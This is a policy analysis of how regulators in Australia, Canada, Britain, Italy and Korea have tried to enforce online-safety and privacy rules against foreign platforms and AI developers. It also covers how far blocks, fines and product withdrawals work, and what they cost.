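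Local staff also give a government some leverage, because they can be questioned in court or, under some laws, prosecuted. A firm can remove that leverage by closing its local office, as X, formerly Twitter, did in Brazil in August 2024 after a judge threatened to arrest its legal representative.

If the firm has no property or staff in the country, the regulator needs a foreign court to enforce the judgment. American courts often do this for a private creditor, such as a supplier whose customer has not paid. They are much less willing to collect another government's fines, and most US states' laws on recognising foreign judgments exclude fines and taxes.

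### Australia's order to X

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, asked the large platforms to take it down, and Meta and Reddit removed the posts altogether, according to the Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*.

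X did not, so the next day the commissioner sent it a removal notice listing 65 posts. X had 24 hours to take "all reasonable steps" to remove them or face a penalty of up to about A$780,000. X agreed to geoblock the posts, which hid them from anyone with an Australian internet address. But the many Australians who use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a server elsewhere, could still watch the video.

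The commissioner asked the Federal Court to order X to hide the posts from users worldwide. Justice Kennett granted an interim injunction to that effect on 22 April, when X's lawyer had only just received the papers and had no formal instructions. The judge extended the injunction twice to give X time to prepare and himself time to consider the arguments, but on 13 May he refused to extend it again.

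In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, Kennett (2024) first agreed with the commissioner about what removal meant. Australian law defines material as removed when no user in Australia can access it, and he read this as covering everyone physically in the country, including people using VPNs, so the geoblock had not removed the video. Neither side seems to have disputed that only worldwide removal would meet this definition.

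However, the notice demanded only reasonable steps. Worldwide removal would clearly have been a reasonable choice for X, since other platforms had done it and it would have broken no American law. The judge treated whether the law could reasonably require it as a separate question, which depended on expense, technical difficulty, the time allowed and the interests of other people, in this case X's users outside Australia. An Australian official would have been deciding what those users could see, which conflicts with the comity of nations, the principle that states respect one another's authority over their own affairs. Parliament could perhaps have given the commissioner such a power, but only by saying so clearly. X could therefore satisfy the notice with a block that it knew some Australians could evade.

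Kennett would have refused the order even if he had read the law differently. Both sides' experts on American law agreed that no US court would enforce it, and people could still find the video on other sites. He wrote that "courts rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced". He also questioned the suggestion that an unenforceable order might still educate or deter X.

The commissioner dropped the case on 5 June 2024, according to the court file in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (Federal Court of Australia, 2024), so no court gave a final ruling on how far a removal notice reaches. Kennett reached his provisional view over a weekend, but another regulator would still be unwise to rely on vague wording for a worldwide order.

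X was less successful when the commissioner wanted information. In 2023 she asked Twitter what it was doing about child abuse material, and X argued that it did not have to answer because the notice was addressed to a company it had since absorbed. X lost in court and again on appeal, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. Answering the questions would not have changed what anyone outside Australia could see. A government would probably also find it easier to make a foreign AI developer report on its safety tests than to make it change how it trains its models.

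### Canada's worldwide order against Google

Canada's Supreme Court had approved a worldwide order seven years earlier in *Google v. Equustek*. Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, makes devices that let different kinds of industrial equipment communicate. Its distributor, Datalink, relabelled Equustek's products as its own and later used Equustek's trade secrets to make a competing product. When Canadian courts ordered Datalink to stop, it left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location.

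Equustek then turned to Google, which had done nothing wrong but was leading customers to Datalink. Google removed 345 pages from the results on its Canadian site, google.ca. But Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its sales were outside Canada. A judge in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and in June 2017 the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority thought that an order limited to Canada would not stop the harm, and that Google had not shown that a worldwide order would break any foreign law. If Google later found such a conflict, it could ask the Canadian court to change the order. The dissenting judges doubted that the order would work and objected that it was in effect permanent, even though Equustek had not yet won its case at trial.

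Google asked a federal court in California for protection from the order, and Equustek did not defend the case. In November 2017 the judge barred Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States, because American law generally shields websites from liability for content that others have written. Google then cited this ruling in asking the British Columbia court to cancel the order. The court refused in 2018 because the American ruling allowed Google to list Datalink's websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

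The American injunction therefore gave Google only limited protection. Nobody could enforce the Canadian order in California, but Google still had offices and a large business in Canada, where a court could punish it for disobeying. A firm with assets or business in a country may have to follow a worldwide order from that country's courts even when its home courts would refuse to enforce it.

The two orders also addressed different harms. Equustek was losing sales around the world, so it needed a worldwide remedy. The eSafety Commissioner wanted to protect people in Australia, which a geoblock mostly did. Theft of an AI model is closer to Equustek's problem because it also does harm across borders.

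### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan, an anonymous American message board, says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act applies to it because of its British audience. 4chan told advertisers that it had over 20 million monthly visitors and that more than 7% of its users were British, which would be about 1.4 million people.

In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content. 4chan did not provide it, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ofcom added fines of £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content and £20,000 over its terms of service. 4chan's lawyer,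 Preston Byrne, responded to the March fines with a picture of a hamster. If 4chan still had no age checks after 2 April, it would owe another £500 a day for up to 60 days.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from applying the Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law protects foreign government bodies from most lawsuits. He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", as quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

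4chan lost the case but may not have to pay Ofcom's fines. Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom could collect them in the United States, but he pointed out that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, writes that it would be a gift to his client if Ofcom tried to collect there. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

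The unpaid fines make Ofcom look weaker than it is. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of Dawes's evidence that, of the nine services that had not paid, four had geoblocked Britain and only three had changed nothing. Geoblocking mostly ends the risk to British children, even if Ofcom never collects the fines. Byrne, who has reason to play down Ofcom's power, says that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He does not say how fully the others complied.

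Ofcom also began with the hardest cases. In *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths, says the regulator's early enforcement concentrated on small, risky services, most of them based overseas. He expects larger firms to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue if they do not. So far the large firms have mostly fought in British courts. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that Meta had sued Ofcom three times but was still engaging with it. Meta, X and TikTok also unsuccessfully challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

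When Ofcom cannot collect a fine, it can sometimes ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but only while the site is still breaking its safety duties. A service that geoblocks Britain can therefore ignore its fine without further consequences there. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek a block for non-payment alone, and against services that have geoblocked Britain but could easily return. 4chan could be blocked under current law if it still has no age checks, and Byrne says it has accepted that risk. Determined users could get around a block with a VPN.

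### The free-speech objection

If Australia can have a video removed worldwide, other governments can claim the same power. Thailand, for example, punishes insults to its king, and could demand that X hide a Canadian's criticism of him from other Canadians. Kennett noted that various regimes might use such a power, and not always for benign purposes. Two American free-speech groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and FIRE, applied to join the case for similar reasons.

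The commissioner replied that she wanted to protect Australians and that a geoblock left too many of them exposed. Other platforms had removed the video without difficulty, and X hides posts under its own rules. This is a good argument that X should have removed the video voluntarily, but it does not justify letting an Australian official decide the matter for people in Canada, especially when most Australians who used a VPN to find the video presumably wanted to see it. The argument for worldwide removal is much stronger for child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere.

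4chan objects even to rules that protect only British users. In a post reproduced in Newswav's *4chan fined £450,000 by Ofcom for not protecting children from pornography* (2026), Ofcom answers that the Act "doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see". Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, compares the Act to the ban on selling unsafe toys to British children, which applies wherever the seller is based (City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*). Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan but says an American company need not help. Ofcom has the better case on that narrower question, because 4chan advertises its British audience and could geoblock it cheaply.

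A rule on securing AI models would still raise the comity problem, even though it would not remove anything people wanted to read, because an Australian regulator would be telling an American company how to run a laboratory in America.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The original maximum penalty was A$49.5 million. The platforms include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X and Reddit, all of which stayed in the country. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has about 2 million people aged 10 to 15, so many children presumably had several accounts.

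Staying in Australia made commercial sense. Suppose under-16s brought in 2% of Meta's published Australian revenue of A$1.46 billion. Closing their accounts would cost Meta about A$29 million a year, while leaving would also cost it the rest of its Australian business. If it stayed and ignored the rule, Australia could fine it and collect the money there. A platform can also comply while challenging the rule in court, as Reddit did in Australia's High Court. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reported in October that the courts would hear challenges to the rule in November.

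The rule has been less successful with children. In eSafety's survey, the share of 10-to-15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% just before the rule to 42.1% in March and April 2026, but 81.5% had still used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks. Some of this use is legal, because the rule covers accounts and a child can watch YouTube without one. South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) cites a British study that found 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 still using social media three months after the rule began.

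In June Prime Minister Albanese said the ban was too easy to avoid. The government planned to double the maximum penalty and let the commissioner demand evidence of what platforms had done to keep children out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026). By September GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026) described the new maximum of A$99 million as already in place. A higher penalty gives platforms a reason to check ages more carefully, though children can still borrow an older person's account.

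### What a regulator could seize from an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Meta than to 4chan, because they have offices in cities such as London and Tokyo and sell to large local companies. A British court can order someone who owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead, so a regulator might be able to collect what British companies owe a developer. If Anthropic's British sales are $1.6 billion a year and customers pay a month in arrears, they owe it about $130 million at any time. The true figure is probably lower, since some customers pay in advance and others buy through Amazon or Google.

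The regulator could collect a fine of that size. But the maximum fine under the Online Safety Act, 10% of worldwide revenue, would be $8 billion for a developer with sales of $80 billion a year. The regulator could seize only a small part of that and would have to threaten the developer's future British sales to get the rest. It would need the same threat to enforce an order about security in a Californian laboratory, because its inspectors could not enter the building without the developer's consent or American help.

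## Blocking an AI service and getting around the block

A regulator that cannot collect a fine from a foreign developer can still try to block the developer's product. Individuals can get around almost any block, but companies do so much less, and companies provide most of the revenue of a developer like Anthropic. A block that individuals evade can therefore still be a serious commercial threat, even though it protects the country poorly against a dangerous model.

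### Methods of blocking

Most blocks rely on a few methods, each with a well-known weakness.

| Block | Who carries it out | Common ways round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse internet addresses from the country | The developer | A VPN |
| Remove the app from local app stores | Apple and Google | The website, a copy already on the phone, or a store account registered abroad |
| Require a phone number or payment card from an approved country | The developer | A rented number, a foreign card, or an account bought from a reseller |
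| Block the website's address | Internet providers, usually under an order | A VPN, or a copy of the site at a new address (a mirror site) |

Users can also reach the same model through another company's product. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run the model without using the developer's service.

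Blocking through internet providers can also be slow. In Britain it takes a court order, and Griffiths told the Lords committee that an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. He also wanted the law to state clearly that an order can extend to mirror sites without another hearing.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Security Affairs, the Garante said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and exposed children to unsuitable answers.

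The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate. The order did not require internet providers to block anything. OpenAI also refunded Italians who had bought a subscription that month.

In April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the suspension and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them, according to its press release *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training, let them have false information about themselves corrected or deleted, and ask Italian users their age.

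ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and given everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. It offered to delete false information about people but said it could not yet make corrections. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

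These changes cost OpenAI little, and some of them applied well beyond Italy. The suspension changed how OpenAI treated users and their data, but the company brought back the same model, trained on the data that the Garante had objected to.

Italy was enforcing a law that every EU country shares, and other European regulators were already looking into ChatGPT, so OpenAI was negotiating over its access to much more than the Italian market. This also gave Italy an advantage that Canada or Australia would lack.

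### How Italians responded

The suspension came with almost no warning, which let the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compare Italian programmers with others who kept their access. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They subtracted the change in Austrian and French output after the ban from the change in Italian output over the same days. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

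That result did not hold in the paper's replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. It finds no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers, identified by their newer accounts, were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day after the ban, compared with an average of 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down by giving them faulty code, or may have distracted them. However, Italian programmers resolved fewer reported bugs and requests.

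*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, finds an immediate 8.7% fall in the productivity of Italian programmers. The studies' results differ so much that the ban's effect on programmers remains uncertain. The ban was also partial, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy.

The evidence that people looked for ways around the ban is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than this estimate on Google's 100-point scale. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a VPN that worked.

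Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. The number of Italians using Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, but the number using its unlisted entry points, called "bridges", rose by about 9%. The two researchers suggest that bridges made ChatGPT less likely to refuse a connection. This is doubtful, because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider, and the connection reaches ChatGPT from the last computer in the chain with or without a bridge.

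Neither measure gives the share of ChatGPT users who regained access. Someone who searches for a VPN may never install one, and many people already had one. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which is a good reason to expect companies to evade a block less often than individuals.

Some people may not try to get around a block even when doing so is free. The 2023 paper cites a field experiment in which researchers gave Chinese internet users tools for getting past state censorship. Access alone did not increase the users' demand for uncensored information, but access combined with encouragement to use it did. ChatGPT users were probably more motivated than the people in the experiment, because they had already formed a habit before they lost access.

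### DeepSeek in Italy and Korea

In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it had never entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. But its website still worked for people who had already registered, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but the company had not appointed the EU representative that the law required.

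DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, appointing a law firm as its local agent on 10 February and suspending new downloads five days later on the privacy regulator's recommendation. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. An official explained that "due to the nature of the internet, blocking is not easy".

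This mild restriction led DeepSeek to make several changes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that from 17 March, DeepSeek let users keep their data out of training. On 10 April it stopped sending the text of users' requests to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It also added age checks. Downloads resumed on 28 April, with a privacy policy in Korean. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, the regulator had not yet verified whether the text already sent abroad had been deleted.

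DeepSeek apparently wanted Korean customers more than Italian ones. The Korean regulator's chair said the company had told him it considered the market important (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025)). A partial block was enough in Korea because DeepSeek wanted to stay. Italy's stricter order achieved less because DeepSeek was willing, at least officially, to give up that market.

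Removing an app also depends on Apple and Google. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked both companies to remove DeepSeek in Germany, but they had to review the request and decide whether to comply (JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025)).

Governments have more control over their own computers. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 Australia had banned DeepSeek from government devices and several Korean ministries had blocked it on theirs. In October 2026 the United States ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order also covers other companies' services built on DeepSeek, which are much harder to track. An agency could delete the app and still have the model inside software it bought from an American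 supplier.

DeepSeek's published weights complicate any ban. A company that runs the model on its own computers does not have to send any data to China, which removes most of the privacy concern. But if the concern is what the model can do, a local copy is worse than the website, because DeepSeek cannot monitor its use or withdraw it.

### The Grok dispute

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the platform, to undress people in photographs, including children. The research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from the week ending 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported.

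Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed later that week. In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, while ministers said they would support the regulator if it sought to block X. Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech (PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026)).

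On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced two further restrictions. The first applied worldwide and stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. The second was a geoblock that stopped users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only in countries where such images were illegal.

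The three Asian governments had restored access by early February, after X made commitments to them. It is hard to say how much their blocks contributed, because X was also facing the British investigation, and California's attorney general opened his own on the day of the announcement.

The restrictions did not work reliably. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

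Ofcom's formal process has been much slower than the threat of a ban. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some accounts without age checks see pornography. It had made no findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If it finds a serious and continuing breach, it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop serving X and to make internet providers block it. Users may get around the block with a VPN, but that would not restore X's advertising.

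British law also left a gap, and a government needs a law that covers a product before it can threaten to block it. In February Ofcom (2026) said that it could investigate what Grok did on X, where users share material with one another, but could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images.

### Exclusion by the developers themselves

Frontier developers already keep their products out of some countries, including China. These restrictions are a useful test of what blocking can achieve, because the developer wants the block to work.

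ChatGPT long required a phone number from a supported country, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software in China from connecting directly to its models. Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Chinese resellers also sold ready-made accounts and access through foreign servers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world that were under majority Chinese ownership, which a VPN does not hide.

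The best figures on evasion come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese laboratories of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories were allegedly using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation that American developers have long complained about (Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). Anthropic had strong commercial and security reasons to keep these laboratories out, but by its account they still gained access on a large scale.

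Ordinary companies are easier to exclude. A bank, for example, wants a contract, an invoice and technical support, and its lawyers will not let it run its systems on an account bought from a reseller. But a developer can only sort customers using the information it has about them, and Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities when it received the US order of June 2026.

A developer that a government has forced out of a market has less reason to block local users thoroughly. It could block Australian internet addresses, as X did with the stabbing video, and keep serving Australians who use a VPN and pay with a foreign card. A regulator could ban it from knowingly selling to local residents, but would again have trouble enforcing the ban abroad.

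### Lost revenue and dangerous capabilities

Suppose the hypothetical developer that sells $2.4 billion a year in one country makes a fifth of those sales to consumers and the rest to companies. The government then bans the product, but 20% of consumers and 2% of companies find a way to keep buying it.

| Customers | Sales before the ban | Share that evades it | Sales after the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
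| Consumers | $480 million | 20% | $96 million |
| Companies | $1,920 million | 2% | $38 million |
| Total | $2,400 million | 5.6% | $134 million |

The developer loses over 94% of its local sales. At a 50% margin, that costs it $1.13 billion a year, compared with $1.2 billion under a perfect ban. The age-check rule in the earlier example had an expected cost of $533 million, so the developer would still rather comply. It would prefer the ban only if evasion preserved more than 55% of its sales.

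The 2% figure for companies is a guess and may be too low, since a bank could buy access through its New York office and share it with staff in London. But even if companies evaded the ban as often as consumers, the developer would lose $960 million a year. The consumer figure may be too high, because some people who evade the ban will use the free version.

The same leaks matter much more if the government is trying to keep people away from a dangerous capability. Suppose the product has 5 million users in the country, so a million still have access after the ban. Suppose also that 100 of the original users would use the model to attack a hospital's computers, each with a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. Without a ban, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 63%.

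If these people evade the ban at the average rate, 20 of them keep access and the chance falls to 18%. But someone planning a crime has a stronger reason to find a VPN than someone who wants help with an essay. If 80 keep access, the chance is still 55%. The ban also doesn't stop attackers in other countries, who can reach the hospital just as easily.

Harm from Grok's images grows with the number of people making them, and many of those people were acting on a whim, so a ban that stopped 80% of users would probably prevent most of the images. But when a few determined people can do most of the damage, a government has to get the developer to make the model safer, and a ban is useful mainly as a threat to make that happen.

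## Weighing the domestic cost when a firm withholds a product

When a firm withholds a product from a country, users there lose access to it, and businesses may lose customers or have to rebuild systems that relied on it. Ministers can lose support if voters blame them rather than the firm. These losses often fall on different people, so their total is a poor guide to how long a government can hold out.

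### What Canadian publishers lost

Meta's news block in Canada is the best-measured case. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, was already collecting Facebook data when Meta completed the block on 9 August 2023 (*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*, 2025).

*When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024), the group's first study, compared average activity on Facebook before and after the block, using posts from June to December 2023. It reports that engagement (reactions, comments and shares) fell by about 64% for national news outlets and 85% for local ones. National outlets probably lost less because more of their readers were abroad and could still see their posts. Almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook within four months.

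A second study, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality*, compared the same few weeks of May and June in 2023 and 2024 across Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Of the 770 outlets active on at least one of these platforms in June 2023, 215 were inactive on all five a year later, and all but three of those were local. Engagement across the five platforms fell by 43%, because gains on TikTok were far too small to replace what outlets had lost on Facebook and Instagram.

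The study also estimates that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news posts a day. This number is much rougher because the researchers could count reactions but not views. They assumed 18 views for every reaction on Facebook and 57 on Instagram, ratios taken from American data.

Meta was also showing people less news for other reasons. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a cumulative fall of about 78% in reactions to news and attributes it largely to changes in how Facebook ranks posts. Some of the year-on-year loss in Canada may therefore have happened even without the block. This is less of a problem for the first study because its daily figures show a sharp drop in engagement when the block began.

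Neither study measured visits to publishers' own websites or lost advertising, so there is no reliable dollar figure for the damage. Publishers as a group also gained C$100 million a year from Google under the same Act. A large newspaper with many subscribers may have gained more than it lost, while a small-town outlet whose readers found it through Facebook probably did not. Some outlets adapted. Digital Journal reports that the founder of The Rover, which covers local issues in Quebec, began posting videos about his reporting.

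### What users saw instead

Facebook's users were about as active after the block as before. Parker, Park and colleagues looked at 1.5 million posts in 589 political and local groups that had often shared Canadian news. The number of posts and the reactions to them did not change, and the number of people posting also held steady in a sample of 60 groups. Members shared screenshots of articles instead of links. The number of screenshots tripled, and they drew as much engagement as the links had.

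Canada's heritage minister, Pascale St-Onge, called the block an "unfortunate and reckless choice" that had let disinformation spread, according to Gulf Times' *Facebook news block leads to political risks*. But early data show that links to known misinformation sites in political groups fell from 2.8% of all links to 1.4%, or from about 80 a day to 37. This count misses false claims that people typed themselves or posted as images.

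The longer-run picture is worse. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that political influencers have taken a growing share of the attention that news organisations used to get, and that rural and small-town communities have suffered most. News organisations have also posted much less on X, so Meta's block is only part of the cause.

Survey results differ on how many Canadians noticed the news block. In September 2023, 47% told the polling firm Leger that they had seen a change in their feeds. In July 2024, the Observatory surveyed 1,463 adults and found that only 22% knew news organisations' posts were blocked on Facebook and Instagram. Much of the gap comes from the questions, because Leger told people about the block before asking whether they had noticed anything, while the Observatory asked whether Canadians could see news organisations' posts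 on each platform. Most Canadians were still unaware of the block in 2026, when the Observatory surveyed 1,518 people for *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026).

There is no sign that Meta lost many users. In the 2024 survey, 86% of Canadians used Facebook or Instagram at least monthly, and 70% of Facebook's users said they still got news there. The survey has no comparable figure from before the block, but its results are consistent with the steady activity in the groups and Meta's claim that use rose. The federal government did stop advertising on both platforms in July 2023, which cost Meta roughly C$10 million a year.

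The ministry responsible for the Online News Act partly funds the Observatory, and the Observatory's reports are openly critical of Meta, so its conclusions call for some caution. However, its finding that Meta barely suffered is inconvenient for the ministry.

### Whom Canadians blamed

Public support for the Act was broad but weak. Maru Public Opinion (2023) surveyed 1,530 adults just before the block, and 58% supported the Act. Support fell to 55% after they heard the companies' arguments, and to 45% after they heard that Meta and Google planned to remove Canadian news. Everyone heard the arguments in the same order, and all the new information counted against the Act, so the poll may exaggerate how far opinion would move in a real debate.

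A few days later, an Angus Reid Institute survey of 1,610 adults, *While Canadians say 'Big Tech' should pay to share Canadian news* (2023), found that 61% of Canadians thought large technology companies should pay for news. However, 48% said the government should back down, while 26% said it should stand firm. Among past Conservative voters, 75% wanted the government to back down, compared with 32% of past Liberal voters.

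By September, with the block in place, 43% supported the Act, 31% opposed it, and 59% wanted Meta to restore news at least in emergencies (Leger's *Opinion on Bill C-18*, 2023; 1,564 respondents). None of the three polls included a direct question about who was to blame. When the question was about the government, the most common answer was that the government should give way, and when it was about Meta, most people wanted Meta to give way. I think many Canadians just wanted the dispute to end, which favours whichever side can wait longer.

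In August 2023, wildfires drove people out of Yellowknife and parts of Kelowna, and residents could not share links to local news on Facebook because of Meta's block. Prime Minister Trudeau called on Meta to lift it. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had already blamed Trudeau for passing a law "to make news articles disappear from the internet", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *It's like 1984*. Both were partly right, since Meta chose to block news but did so in response to the Act.

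The block became a political problem again during the wildfires of summer 2025. While a fire burned near Kelowna, a reporter asked the new prime minister, Mark Carney, about repealing the Act, and he promised to "look for all avenues" to spread local news. Gabrielle Gallant, a former press secretary to Ontario Liberals, called for repeal in Policy Options in February 2026, although she accepted that it would be a victory for Meta. The Liberals had won the 2025 election with the block in place, but it kept giving opponents and even allies a reason to ask them to back down.

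### AI products withheld from Europe

The EU offers the most examples of firms delaying AI products. Its market is far larger than that of any mid-sized state, so the firms had more reason to return.

| Product | Announced reason | Length of the delay | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information | About two months from the wide release in May 2023 | Launched in July 2023 with extra privacy controls |
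| Meta AI, an assistant | The same regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts | About nine months from June 2024 | Launched in March 2025 with fewer functions |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text | "Unpredictable" European regulation | From September 2024, with no end date | The licence for Llama 4 still excluded EU companies in April 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | The Digital Markets Act (DMA) | About five months from October 2024 | Launched in March 2025, with the DMA still in force |
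| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | The DMA | No launch date as of August 2026 | Talks continuing in the summer of 2026 |

Google did not release Bard in Canada until February 2024, seven months after releasing it in the EU. For much of that time, the company was in dispute with the Canadian government over news payments.

Apple has delayed Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, in the EU. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, notes that Apple gave no timeline for releasing it there. The DMA requires Apple to give rival assistants access to the same iPhone functions as its own. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple argues that this would let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without proper safeguards. Apple proposed releasing Siri AI and then phasing in, over 18 months, an intermediary program to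 control that access.

The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* describes the same proposal as a request for an exemption of 18 months or more, and adds that nothing in the DMA bans the launch. A Commission spokesman compared the request to asking a police officer for permission to speed (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)). Both descriptions may be accurate. Apple would have worked towards compliance, and its own assistant would have had an advantage over every rival for up to 18 months.

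Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke with the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). Apple still had no launch date in mid-August, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026).

### Exits, compliance delays and bargaining

A firm's announcement rarely settles why it is withholding a product, because blaming the law costs it nothing. Its later behaviour is better evidence.

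In a true exit, the firm stops trying to offer the product. Meta and Google did this in 2025, when they stopped carrying political advertising in the EU because of new transparency rules. Meta's multimodal Llama models look similar, since Meta wrote the EU exclusion into the licence and kept it for the next generation.

A firm that delays a product to comply with regulation usually has a specific task to finish, and it launches once that is done. Bard fits this pattern well. Google answered the Irish regulator's questions, added controls and launched within weeks, without any change in the law. Meta AI mostly fits too, although it launched in Britain in October 2024, five months before it reached the EU.

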